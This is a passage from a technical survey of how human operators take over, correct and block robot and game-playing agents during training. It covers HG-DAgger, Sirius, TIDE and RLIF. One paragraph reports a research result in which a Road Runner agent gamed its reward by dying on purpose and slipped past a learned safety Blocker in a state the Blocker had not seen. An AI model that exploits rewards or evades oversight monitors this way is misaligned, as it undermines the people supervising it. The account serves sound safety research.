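Much of this improvement comes from the quality of the automated help. When Lin and colleagues replaced the learned gate with random choices in fixed proportions, success fell from 88% to 75% on one task and from 85% to 80% on another. When they removed the hand-structured program, success fell to zero on both. Someone has to write such a program for each kind of task, and the program must recognise the objects and find a workable plan, which may be impossible in a situation nobody foresaw.

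The 0.77% figure counts only the steps the operator controlled, not the time they spent watching the robot, ready to override it if it became unsafe. Some form of help, nearly all of it automated, was in control for 56% of training steps.

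## Taking control, correcting the agent and handing control back

A gate determines only when a person steps in. The operator of the mug robot might then press a stop button, say "a bit higher" or steer the arm all the way to the rack. The more the operator specifies, the more skill the intervention usually takes, and the more the agent can learn from it in later training.

| Form | What the operator specifies | Skill and speed needed | Record left for training |
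|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or blocking | That an action must not happen | Little skill, but a reaction before the action takes effect | A yes-or-no label for each action, and any safe substitute |
| Suggested route or goal | Where to go, but not how to move | A click or a drawn line, while the robot can wait | A destination or path without motor commands |
| Instruction | What to change, in words | No manual skill, but several seconds or more to phrase | A sentence that software must translate into movement |
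| Small physical adjustment | A push added to the agent's own motion | A light touch at the right moment | The difference between the agent's motion and the better one |
| Full takeover | Every movement for a while | Practice with the controller and quick reactions | Observations paired with the operator's actions |

The operator might suggest a goal by clicking on an empty slot in the rack, leaving the movements to the policy. This helps only if the policy can already make those movements. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* that methods that steer a policy by choosing among its own proposals can't produce a motion it would never propose.

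Small physical adjustments suit tasks such as pressing a plug into a socket, where the robot's movement is nearly right. The operator pushes the arm while the policy keeps running, and the push is added to the policy's motion. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that uses such corrections to train a residual policy, an extra network that outputs only a change to the robot's action.

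A full takeover produces the most detailed record, which can still be short. In a rice-scooping task, Moletta and colleagues compared 60 full demonstrations, lasting 869 seconds in total, with a set of 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers, lasting 466 seconds.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied blocking as a way to keep an agent safe during its first training. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

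The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over the blocking while the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. They set its threshold low enough that it blocked some safe actions, because missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a safe action.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that had played no part in its training, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

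Penalties were less effective without blocking, and in all three games agents that received only the penalty kept causing occasional catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to avoid the zone, it rarely encountered it again, and further training weakened the avoidance. When the researchers switched learning off, attempts to enter the zone fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per game, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions partly at random.

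Blocking failed in Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The corner looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. Like the agents it supervised, the Blocker was unreliable in situations its training had not covered, and the agent's search for reward led it to one.

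The other obstacle was the cost in human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days. This amount of human time is a serious problem for deployed agents, because they are designed to make dangerous mistakes rarely.

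The experiments also included only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. An operator can stop a robot arm from letting go of a mug, but blocking the arm's actions doesn't help once the mug is falling.

### Correcting with words

Kwon and colleagues tested how much a single sentence can do for a VLA whose weights stay frozen. A person watches a failed attempt and writes, for example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates this into a direction, a rough size and a time window. The software then adds a small push $\delta_t$ to the policy's action $a_t$ during that window:

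$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t$$

"More" means between 50% and 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The push builds up and fades within the window, and the policy controls the rest of the motion. Because the person writes the sentence after the failure, it can help only later attempts.

An added push can change how far or how hard the robot moves, but not which object it reaches for. To see how often such a push would be enough, the researchers sorted the failures of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks outside their training. The robot reached for the right target but misjudged the movement in only 22–23% of failing instructions. In about half, it misread a spatial phrase, for example taking "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the camera image. In most of the others it picked the wrong object, and in a few it abandoned the task after the first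 step.

On a real robot whose base the researchers had moved, the method raised success at picking up and placing a familiar object from 10 to 30 out of 30 attempts in each of two conditions, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Each failing run of ten attempts got its own corrective sentence, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write. One sentence could serve all ten attempts because the robot missed its grasp in a similar way each time. The robot failed all 30 attempts at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it never got beyond the first step.

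The simulation results are less clear. Corrected retries rescued 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones, but the researchers did not compare them with uncorrected retries, so luck accounts for some of these rescues. A correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. When the researchers applied one to all 50 attempts at a microwave task, it rescued five of the nine failures but ruined eight of the 41 successes. Corrections written by GPT-5 mini, a small language model given the same videos, did not rescue any failures. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the person's sense of size and timing is what matters, but a test of one model with a simple prompt is limited evidence.

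*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines a takeover with words to get a correction that applies more widely. The operator takes control, shows the robot a better movement and describes the aim, such as keeping the mug upright while placing it on a plate. The description makes clear which aspect of the movement matters, while the movement provides the distances and angles that the description lacks. A vision-language model uses both to write a short program with a condition, such as the mug being near the plate, and a quantity to keep low, such as the mug's tilt. The software checks that this quantity was higher just before the takeover than during the correction. If it wasn't, the model revises the program.

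Later, when the condition holds and the cost gets too high, the system draws several action chunks from the frozen VLA, predicts how each would move the relevant objects, and runs the one with the lowest cost. In one test, the researchers used a single correction to teach the robot not to hit a coffee machine's steam handle. They then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system prevented the collision every time.

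On three real tasks, with three to six corrections each, a robot using OopsieRecover completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-mug task, its success rate reached 84% after eight corrections, compared with 28% for HG-DAgger, a standard method that fine-tunes the policy to copy the operator's takeovers. The paper is inconsistent about whether HG-DAgger had the same number of corrections or three times as many. The simulated tests favoured OopsieRecover because it used the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each action, which no real robot can do. OopsieRecover can only choose among the movements it samples, so it fails if none of them would work.

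### One takeover from start to finish

Suppose the mug robot carries out 20 actions per second, and its policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions but replaces it with a new chunk after the first 10. These settings come from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The other timings in this example are invented.

At 0 seconds, the arm begins to carry the mug too low, towards the edge of the dishwasher door. The operator notices at 0.8 seconds and squeezes the trigger of a hand-held controller at 1.1 seconds. (The section on the quality of interventions covers real reaction times.) The system by Moletta and colleagues continuously stores the latest camera images and arm positions in a rolling buffer, so the recording also includes the moments that led to the takeover.

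The policy issued its latest chunk at 1.0 seconds, so 28 of the 30 actions, or 1.4 seconds of movement, have not yet run. The software has to discard them. If they kept running, the arm would work against the operator, and if they resumed after the takeover, they would be based on a position the arm had left seconds earlier. In *RAPID* (2026), Song, Zhang and colleagues stop executing the policy's actions as soon as the operator requests control, and leave the handover period out of the training data.

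The operator's hand is almost never where the robot's gripper is. If the software sent the hand's absolute position to the robot, a hand 20 cm too high would make the arm leap 20 cm upwards. Many systems therefore record both positions at the moment of takeover, $t_0$, and pass on only the hand's movement since then:

$$x_{\text{robot}}(t) = x_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \bigl(x_{\text{hand}}(t) - x_{\text{hand}}(t_0)\bigr)$$

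At $t_0$ the bracket is zero, so the arm stays where it is. The same idea works for rotation. Hu and colleagues use this method with virtual-reality controllers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexHiL*, use it with a marked cube that the operator holds in front of a camera, while a glove controls the robot's fingers. Song and colleagues apply it to the base, torso, head and both hands of a humanoid, so the operator only needs to roughly match the robot's posture. Another solution is to move the robot gradually into the operator's pose before handing over, but this adds movements unrelated to the task to the recording.

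From 1.1 to 4.0 seconds, the operator lifts the mug clear of the door and brings it above the rack. Moletta and colleagues keep all of a correction like this for training, except the pauses, while Han and colleagues keep only the part from the last intervention to the end of the task.

Before handing back control, the operator has to judge whether the policy can continue from the current position. A mug just clear of the door may still be lower than any mug in the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues help the operator judge this with a heat map, laid over the camera view, of where the grippers spent time in the original demonstrations.

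At 4.0 seconds the operator releases the trigger, and the policy predicts a new chunk from the current observation. If it outputs absolute positions, its first command may be a position typical of its training, away from where the operator left the arm. In one release recorded by Song and colleagues, the command for the robot's right hand jumped by 1.2 cm in one direction and 8.3 cm in another. In a second recorded release, with their own policy, which predicts changes from the last command, the hand continued smoothly. These single examples don't show how often either outcome occurs.

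Removing the jump doesn't change what the policy has learned. A policy that favours the low path can lower the mug again over the next second or two, but more smoothly. Until further training changes this, the operator can avoid a repeat only by releasing control where the policy's usual behaviour is safe.

### Intervening before the error

An operator who can see what the robot is about to do can intervene before it goes wrong. In PHIL, Jiang and colleagues' system, the operator wears a headset that draws the policy's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the real workspace. Two coloured lines trace the tips of the gripper, and the gap between them shows whether the gripper will be open or closed. In the mug example, the lines could already run into the dishwasher door at 0 seconds, and the operator could take over before the arm got there.

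During the takeover, the policy still makes a prediction every half second, but the robot doesn't carry it out. The operator sees each prediction and releases the trigger when the latest looks acceptable. PHIL treats the earlier predictions as rejected and pairs each with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same moment, which it treats as better. For example, if the takeover lasts from 1.1 to 4.0 seconds, the policy makes predictions at 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 seconds. The last counts as accepted, so the takeover yields four pairs. The robot's actions in the final pair run from 3.0 to 4.5 seconds, so they include half a second of the policy's own movement after release.

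Training then makes the policy favour the executed chunk $A^+$ over the rejected chunk $A^-$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell(A^-) - \ell(A^+)]\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ measures how poorly the policy reproduces a chunk from the observation at that moment, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply the comparison counts. The loss shrinks as the policy becomes better at producing the correction than the rejected movement. The policy also continues to train on its original demonstrations.

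Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove, and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy trained on five attempts with corrections and then made 25 test attempts. For a policy trained from scratch on a few demonstrations, average success was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger. For a pretrained vision-language-action model, it was 76.9% with PHIL and 57.8% with HG-DAgger.

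These comparisons changed two things at once, because HG-DAgger copied corrections that operators had made without the preview, often after an error had begun. The researchers separated the two effects on the first policy, using the fewest demonstrations. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks.

| Training method | Corrections without preview | Corrections with preview | Mixture of both |
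|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the corrections (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Comparing the pairs (PHIL) | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Neither the preview nor the pairs helped much alone, but together they raised success from 37% to 54%. However, copying a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well, at 52%, and on the lemon task it did better, at 60% against 40%. PHIL's advantage over ordinary copying therefore depends heavily on which corrections the copying method receives. PHIL did very badly when trained on the mixture, with no successes on the carrot task. The cause is unclear, but a team that has late corrections should not assume that it can add them to PHIL's training.

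The evidence is stronger that early corrections lead to fewer needless movements. A late correction usually begins by backing away from an error, and a policy that copies it may back away when nothing is wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted such movements in successful attempts by policies trained with HG-DAgger, and found 214 in 120 attempts after training on late corrections and 21 in another 120 after training on early ones.

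### Rewinding before correcting

Backing away is useful when something really has gone wrong, and RaC is designed to teach it. The operator first returns the robot to a state like those earlier in the demonstrations, then completes the current step. The attempt ends there because the robot would otherwise start the later steps from states it had reached only with human help.

Going back to a familiar state helps because retrying from there is often easier to learn than repairing a mistake from an unfamiliar state. To hang a shirt, a robot must fit the hanger into the collar precisely, but it can start again from many acceptable positions. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A robot that gets the collar right half the time would succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time, if it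 can always get back to a starting position.

People give few examples of recovery unless asked to. When Hu and colleagues dropped the rule about going back first, the recordings contained three to ten times as much forward correction as recovery, compared with at most twice as much under the rule. After training by imitation on five hours of data, their robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier system had reached 75% with about 89 hours of data, although on different equipment. In their own laboratory, the method needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations and consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

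RaC and PHIL measure different things, though their advice about recovery movements seems opposite. PHIL counts unnecessary recoveries, while most of RaC's tasks have five or more steps, and the robot may need to retry any of them. RaC's successful attempts did take longer. The good result for HG-DAgger with mixed corrections also suggests that a policy can benefit from some recovery examples without learning only from them.

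*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) automates the rewinding. The robot stores its last three seconds of movement and plays them backwards when the operator presses a button. The operator can then disturb the scene to add variety before demonstrating the difficult part. On four tasks, including assembling a sandwich and inserting a connector, the robot's score passed 0.9 out of 1 within three to five rounds of corrections. With 44.5% as much data, the system matched the results of other ways of collecting demonstrations, though this comparison tests the whole system and not rewinding alone.

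Automatic rewinding saves the operator effort, but the robot learns less about recovery. Genie Centurion trains its policy only on what the operator does after the rewind, whereas RaC also trains on the operator's movement back, so its policy can learn to retreat and retry without help. Rewinding also restores only the arm's position, so a mug that has tipped over will still be on its side.

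## Learning from corrections by imitation

A takeover leaves a recording of what the robot observed and what the operator did in response. The simplest way to learn from it is to add it to the original demonstrations and train the policy to copy all of the data, a method known as behaviour cloning. Training looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

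Here $D$ is the combined data. The takeover in the mug example lasted 2.9 seconds at 20 actions per second, so it adds 58 observation-action pairs. The method needs no reward or critic, so it is easy to apply to large models.

### Why the agent's own states matter

Suppose a policy has learned only from demonstrations and picks the wrong action in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations its demonstrator got into. In a task of $T$ steps, the chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case of compounding error, every later step goes wrong too. If each bad step costs one unit, the expected cost is at most

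$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 50.5 bad steps out of 100, even though the policy was right 99% of the time on the demonstrator's path. If slips are independent, the exact figure is about 37, because slips after the first add no more bad steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the looser bound $\epsilon T^2$, which here equals 100, all the steps in the task. Doubling the length of the task quadruples this bound.

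DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", begins with an expert demonstrating the task. Engineers train a policy on the demonstrations and run it, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken there. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the total, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

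To see why this helps, imagine that the agent acts for the first $t$ steps of an attempt and the expert finishes it. Compare this with an attempt in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ in a single action. If the agent's action matches the expert's, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the extra cost is at most some amount $u$, the price of one mistake when an expert deals with the consequences. Going from an attempt that is all expert to one that is all agent takes $T$ such changes, so

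$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of one step, $u$ is 1 and the example gives 1 extra bad step instead of 50 or 100. With $u = 5$ it gives 5. If a mistake ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 100.

In the first calculation, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the demonstrator's situations, while in the second it is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, which are more varied and harder to get right. DAgger collects labels in the agent's situations to make a low error rate there achievable.

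Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person as the expert. Policies trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected one lap of labels per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, a policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further back, so its demonstrations never included a character pressed against a wall.

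### How far the theory holds up

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the penalty for copying demonstrations can also grow only linearly with $T$, instead of quadratically. Their result requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, a policy that could in principle match the expert exactly, and training with the logarithmic loss shown above. They also proved that no interactive method can do better in general under those conditions, when labelled data is counted in whole attempts.

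Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found an advantage for interaction by counting individual labelled states instead. In their analysis, labels on the agent's own states are better value when each costs much less than $R/\mu$ times as much as a step of demonstration. $R$ is the range of the total reward, and $\mu$ plays the same role as $u$. If $R$ is 100 and recovering from a mistake loses 5 of that reward, the ratio is 20, so a label could cost several times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worth it. In tests on four simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning on several with half as many labels. The labels came from a trained network, so the tests did not measure the effects of human fatigue or hesitation.

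For robots, the case for interaction is probably stronger than Foster and colleagues' result suggests. Motor commands are continuous, so a copy is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this growth. The paper also proves that plain copying avoids it if the demonstrations are varied enough.

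### What real operators cannot supply

DAgger's guarantee depends on several assumptions about the person providing the labels. One is that this person can easily recover from the agent's mistakes. That holds when the agent carries a mug too low, because the operator can lift it, but not when the agent has broken the mug.

The guarantee is also useful only if some policy can copy the operator well in all the states the agent visits. Operators often see things the robot's cameras don't, so two identical images may require different actions. Operators also have their own ways of doing a task. In the data that Teegavarapu and colleagues collected, people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy that copies both strategies may switch between them partway through the task.

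When each round contains only a few attempts, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. For $u = 1$ and $T = 100$, that is around 10,000 rounds, while the racing game needed 15. The bound explains why the method works but is of little use for planning how many corrections to collect.

The most practical difficulty with DAgger is that people must label actions while they are not fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) describe this problem for drivers in *HG-DAgger*. In one version of DAgger, the driver's steering never reaches the wheels, so the driver gets no feedback. In another, a weighted coin toss at each time step determines whether the car follows the driver's command or the policy's. The car then seems to respond late, so drivers over-correct, and the policy learns from the over-corrections.

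### Keeping only the periods of human control

HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, uses an operator-run gate instead, so the person has uninterrupted control from the takeover until the car is safe again. Only the time steps under human control go into the training data. With the gate $g$ equal to 1 during a takeover, round $i$ adds

$$D_i = \{(o_t, a^h_t) : g_t = 1\}$$

where $o_t$ is the policy's observation and $a^h_t$ the person's action.

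Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. Each policy started from 10,000 labels of ordinary driving and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the coin toss gave the policy control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the drivers' labels had got worse, but did not test this directly.

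Kelly and colleagues also ran the policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The car collided once and left the road six times under behaviour cloning, did each once under DAgger, and did neither under HG-DAgger. The tests used only five layouts of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further trials. They warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

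Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a threshold for disagreement between several copies of the policy. They recorded the disagreement at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, cars that started in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. Engineers can use this method to set a novelty detector from an operator's decisions.

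DAgger labels every state the agent reaches, and its guarantee depends on this, but HG-DAgger has no labels for stretches when the agent was doing well or starting to go wrong. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the policy learns how to recover from errors but not how to stay where it should be, though the original demonstrations partly make up for this. Long takeovers are also a problem, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), because they may take the robot far from the states its own policy would reach.

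One remedy is to make the takeover less abrupt. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the operator's commands with the policy's. The proportions depend on how similar the two sets of commands are, how uncertain the policy is and how much the person is intervening. The method beat HG-DAgger by at least 30 percentage points on both real-world tasks, and it made data collection faster in a user study.

Another approach is to keep some of the robot's own behaviour in the training data. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes a box-folding robot that reached only 24% after training on demonstrations. Its engineers then recorded whole attempts, and in the first round about 30% of this data was human intervention. Training on a mixture of whole attempts and interventions worked better than training on either alone. This was partly because the robot happened to be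 in a cage during the demonstrations but not during the interventions, so a policy trained on the interventions alone could pick up false associations with the missing cage.

### Weighting data by who acted and when

Once the robot's own actions are in the data, corrections can disappear among them. If a month's recordings contain 30,000 pairs, the 58 from the mug takeover make up 0.2% of the training loss. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this by sorting the data into classes and weighting each differently. Their system, Sirius, has four classes:

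- demonstrations, which people recorded before deployment
- interventions, in which the operator is in control
- pre-interventions, the last 15 robot actions before each takeover
- autonomous actions, which are all the robot's other actions

An operator takes over because something has already started to go wrong. Liu and colleagues' operator took about 2 seconds to react, enough time for the robot to take roughly 15 actions. Copying these actions from just before the takeover would teach the policy to repeat the mistake, so Sirius gives them no weight.

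Let $P(c)$ be the share of class $c$ in the recordings and $P^*(c)$ the share it should have in training. Sirius minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,c)\sim D}\left[\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

It sets the interventions' share to one half and the pre-interventions' share to zero. Demonstrations keep their true share, and autonomous actions get what remains. The weights for an invented set of recordings would be:

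| Class | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight of each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Intervention | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Pre-intervention | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Autonomous | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, over three rounds of deployment and retraining. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods. The most similar of these methods also raises the share of interventions to half of the training data but treats everything else as a single class. The real-robot figure comes from one training run per method and 32 attempts with each final policy. The figure may also partly reflect the operator's habits, because a single person supervised each task.

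In the simulated tasks, removing the special weight given to any one class of data lowered success. Success was highest when interventions made up half of the training data, and lower when they made up more or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections and a larger one leaves the data too uniform.

Attempts with many interventions were also the most useful to store. When Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 attempts, as little as 15% of the total, and discarded those with the fewest interventions first, the policy performed at least as well as with all the data and trained twice as fast. None of the other four rules for discarding data produced this result.

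Han and colleagues apply similar weights to a VLA that controls a robot hand. Their system keeps only the part of each attempt from the last takeover onward, so it discards the pre-intervention actions but also any good autonomous actions that came earlier.

Fixing the window at 15 actions assumes that operators always react equally fast. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that people get distracted, or wait to see whether the agent will recover, and may wait longer as they come to trust it. If a driver grabs the wheel just before the car would hit a tree, the recording shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road. A longer window would catch the original error but also discard harmless actions.

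In their method, the operator estimates afterwards how late each intervention was. The method then learns a cost for each action from many comparisons between stretches of driving that led to an intervention and stretches that didn't. The final policy is trained both to copy the operator and to avoid high-cost actions, so even states without a human label affect it. In simulation, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignore the delay.

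### Training while the robot works

Sirius retrains between rounds of deployment, whereas TIDE, the system in *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), updates the policy while the robot is still working. TIDE starts with a large pretrained model that has already trained on demonstrations of the task and predicts both future video and a sequence of 50 actions. An operator takes over from the robot when necessary, and a separate computer trains the policy on the recordings. The computer issues a new version after every five successful attempts, and the robot switches to it only between attempts. Each session took less than an hour, with training on eight high-end GPUs.

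TIDE labels a chunk "human" if the operator performed all 50 actions and "policy" if the robot did. It excludes chunks that contain both from training. The label is an extra input to the model, so the model learns two versions of the behaviour that share most of their parameters. Whenever the robot acts on its own, the software sets the label to "human" so that the model uses the version learned from the operator.

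The label records who acted but not how well. The last policy chunk before a takeover may contain the start of the mistake, and TIDE still trains on it. This should do less harm than in ordinary behaviour cloning, because the model learns that chunk under a label that the robot doesn't use when it acts. A takeover of fewer than 50 steps, or about 1.7 seconds, produces no human chunk.

TIDE draws five of every six training samples from the current session and one from the original demonstrations. Within the session's data, it samples human and policy chunks equally often. Without this balancing, the corrections would have little effect on training, since people controlled less than 4% of the recorded time steps in the one task with published counts. TIDE discards all failed attempts.

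Gu and colleagues tested four tasks on a two-armed robot: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel on a hanger, and packing a metal chain into a box. Each method made 20 attempts per task without human help. They scored full completion and also task progress, the average share of a task's milestones that the robot reached. TIDE was compared with three alternatives, all starting from the same policy:

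- the starting policy with no further training
- further training on new demonstrations, matched in amount to TIDE's data
- a fixed-policy version, which collected interventions for as long as TIDE did but trained only afterwards, with the same method and the same number of updates

TIDE and the fixed-policy version both made more progress than the other two on all four tasks. This supports DAgger's central claim that data from the agent's own states are more useful than the same amount of extra demonstration data.

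Updating during the session made little difference to the final result. TIDE and the fixed-policy version completed the bit task equally often. TIDE completed one more attempt on each towel task and two more on the chain, a lead of four attempts in 80, which could easily be chance. Gu and colleagues call the two comparable. In theory, updating should help because an improved policy reaches new states where the operator can correct it, but an hour on one task may be too short for that to matter. TIDE does provide a better policy during the session itself, without a separate round of retraining.

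The researchers also removed parts of the method, on the bit task only:

| Version | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Full TIDE | 80.0% |
| Without source labels | 65.0% |
| Human chunks only | 67.5% |

The order makes sense because, without labels, the model has to fit the robot's and the operator's actions as if they were the same behaviour, and with human chunks alone it loses most of the session's data. But the evidence is thin. Each attempt has two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so 20 attempts contain 40. Full TIDE reached 32, against 26 and 27 for the reduced versions. Gu and colleagues also did not repeat the training sessions, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between sessions.

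### What imitation cannot do

All the bounds above are relative to the expert's performance, even if the expert performs poorly. Copying may average out an operator's random slips, but the loss does not reward doing the task faster or more safely than the operator does. For example, if operators always pause before a grasp, the policy learns to pause there too.

Behaviour cloning can only make recorded actions more probable, so the usual way to handle a bad action is to leave it out of training. Sirius excludes the moments before a takeover, and TIDE leaves out failed attempts altogether. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the data. The missing attempts are likely to include the hardest situations, in which even the operator could not complete the task.

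**The learner needs to tell good corrections from bad ones.** In the invented recordings above, Sirius would give an intervention five times the weight of a demonstration whether the operator rescued the mug or fumbled it. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants' corrections were on average worse than demonstrations, and often did not bring the robot closer to success. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adding corrections helps only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

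Weighting actions by their results instead of by who performed them can ease the last two limits. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, link the recorded states into a graph and search it for routes to the goal. An action chunk gets more weight if it moves the robot along such a route. Clumsy detours therefore get little weight even in successful attempts, and the useful parts of failed attempts are still used for training. The policy still copies recorded actions, whereas learning from reward as well as corrections can favour actions that no operator has shown it.

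## Learning from corrections by reinforcement learning

When the operator lifts the mug clear of the dishwasher door, the recording captures a movement the robot can copy. The takeover is also evidence that the robot's last few actions were going wrong, and the recording ends with the attempt's success or failure. Reinforcement learning can use all three, because a critic can assign low values as well as high ones and can evaluate the operator's actions by their results.

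Most of the methods below train the critic by bootstrapping, which means fitting its estimate for one step to its own estimate for the next. If action $a$ takes the robot from state $s$ to $s'$ and earns reward $r$, the target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would choose in $s'$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$ and moves the policy towards actions with high values. Through this chain of targets, a reward at the end of a task reaches the steps that led to it. Any change to the value of a human-controlled step also travels backwards, including to the mistake that made the person step in.

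Reinforcement learning can use a human correction as a penalty on the robot, extra experience, a label on the data or a hint about what to try.

### Corrections as a penalty

It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, train the robot on the timing of interventions. Their method, short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", uses no task reward. Its reward is

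$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person steps in immediately after action } a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Bootstrapping spreads this penalty to earlier actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 actions per second, an action that leads to a takeover one second later gets a value of about $-0.82$. RLIF can therefore penalize actions taken before the operator reacted, without the fixed window that Sirius uses. The operator's actions also go into the training data, but the method does not require the policy to copy them.

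Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ can fall short of the best possible one:

$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^{*} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{*} - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the operator's own way of acting, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the behaviour against which the operator judges the robot. In words, the robot does at most slightly worse than the better of the two. The error term grows with $\delta$, the size of the mistakes the operator tolerates, and with $\epsilon$, how often the learned policy differs from those two ways of acting.

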